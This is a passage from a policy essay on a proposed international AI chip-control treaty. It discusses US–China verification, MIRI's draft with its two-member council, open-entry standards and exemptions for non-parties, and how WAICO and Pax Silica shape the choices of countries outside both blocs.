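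The obstacle is that neither government trusts the other to keep such an agreement. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, told Fox News in September that China's compliance would be impossible to verify, according to the Associated Press. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. Both points are fair and compatible, because each side is asking the other to accept inspection first. MIRI proposes letting each country verify the other independently. But Trump said at Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so for now the American government does not want the treaty, whatever China would accept.

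Inviting a country to cooperate while denying it chips may also make the invitation less believable. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development, cooperating with China and continuing to limit its chip purchases. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. State media might have attacked any American proposal, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain from Amodei's plan, since the chip limits would stay whether or not it cooperated.

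A joint treaty would create a different problem for other countries. The Tribune's article warns that a US–China dialogue about avoiding war could become an effort to set rules for other countries, and argues that the two have built "a private room for themselves". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at WAICO's launch conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking beside Xi and welcomed WAICO, but his criticism applies equally to a two-member council with power over other countries' chips.

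MIRI's draft is very vulnerable to this objection because of its two-member council, and its halt on large training runs makes the problem worse. India has consistently argued that AI governance must not be used to freeze the gap in capability between countries, and a halt at today's level would do almost exactly that. Members without frontier models could use American or Chinese ones, but access is less secure than owning a model, as foreign users of Fable found in June.

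Scher and colleagues would reply that a slower, more democratic body might fail to prevent extinction, which would be worse for India than a capability gap. This argument depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, and it persuades only governments that already share their view of the risk. The draft could meet part of the objection without slowing emergency decisions. Both powers could keep their veto over raising the training limit, and a larger council, like the one in MIRI's earlier web draft, could decide who may join and who may buy chips.

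The rivalry may also protect smaller countries. The Tribune's article suggests that competition for markets may keep Washington and Beijing from colluding and give countries like India some leverage. This argument is persuasive as long as each power wants the other's customers. A treaty that gave them joint control over access to chips would take much of that leverage away from governments that now play one off against the other.

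### Open entry, exemptions and shared benefits

If China does not help found the treaty, members can still make it easier for China and its partners to join later. They could write a standard and let any country that meets it join and buy chips. The standard would need to bind the founders too, and the treaty would need to provide inspection on request, reasons for any refusal and a way to appeal. The United States lacked most of these procedures in the shrimp case, so they would also help members in a trade dispute.

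The MIRI drafts have no rules on entry, and Pax Silica's members have not published a standard that a country could meet to join. WAICO seems easier to join, but it does not appear to set any AI safety rules for its members, so other countries can't learn anything about a government's conduct from its membership.

Open entry would most help countries that are willing to regulate but do not want to join an American coalition. It would help China less, at least at first, because a Chinese government that suspected the inspectors of working for its rivals would refuse them however fair the written standard was. Members could reduce this suspicion by recruiting inspectors from countries in both camps, such as Kenya or Kazakhstan, although those countries have few people with the expertise.

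An exemption for compliant non-parties, like the Montreal Protocol's, would let a country follow the rules without the political difficulty of signing. CoCom's members treated neutral countries similarly. In the 1980s the United States offered easier licences to countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland if they controlled the re-export of Western technology. Those governments could not join a Western embargo without giving up their neutrality, but they could stop their companies from reselling restricted goods. An exemption in a chip treaty might suit India, which belongs to Pax Silica, stays out of WAICO and hosted this year's summit of the BRICS group, whose other members include China and Russia. The exemption would weaken the pressure to ratify, but members should accept that if they fear a rival bloc more than a short membership list, provided the exempt country admits inspectors.

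Poorer countries may care more about getting AI than about joining a safety treaty. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that policy discussions in the Global South have focused more on opportunities for development, while policymakers and researchers in richer countries have stressed the risks. China has designed WAICO to appeal to this interest in development. EconoTimes reports that China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building skills and capacity in those countries. A treaty that offered them only inspections and the threat of losing chips would be less attractive.

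Members could respond with computing time, access to good models and training for local engineers, along the lines of O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*. These benefits would have to be substantial and have lasting funding, because countries can compare them with free Chinese models. Members would also have to decide whether countries that belong to WAICO may receive them. Excluding those countries would be another way of making governments take sides.

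The Carnegie paper expects several overlapping institutions with different memberships, and accepts that AI governance will be somewhat fragmented. This could suit a chip treaty, because a small group of suppliers could run the export rules while the UN or other bodies with wide membership handled standards and aid. A country could then work with WAICO on open-source software and still admit the treaty's inspectors to its data centres. However, no single body would be responsible if a developer exploited gaps between the institutions.

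### If the blocs already exist

A sceptic can reply that the blocs have already hardened. The American chip controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency are both years old. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the H200 chips that Washington now lets them buy, because China is building its own supply. The Associated Press reports that some observers regard WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. On this view, a treaty clause would extend an existing American policy to the other parties, and China would have little reason to react more strongly than it already has.

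This argument is sound for China's chip industry, which has ample reason to grow without a treaty. It is weaker for other countries, many of which have avoided choosing a bloc. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the September call. Kazakhstan and Kenya signed the call and were also founding members of WAICO. This overlap means that the blocs are not yet fixed, but it does not prove that these countries would stay neutral if chips were at stake. The commitments require little, so a government can easily sign several.

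A clause could harden rival blocs, depending on how members wrote it. If it refused chips to every non-party, Kenya would have to join the treaty or turn to China, which could not yet supply the hardware in quantity. If Kenya could keep buying chips by letting inspectors into its few large data centres, it would have no reason to leave either group. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all founding members of WAICO, already face the American licence rule of November 2026, which gives their governments no way to end the requirement by regulating AI. A treaty with an open standard would be better for them than the present controls, but one that excluded them because of their ties with China would give them good reason to help build the rival system.
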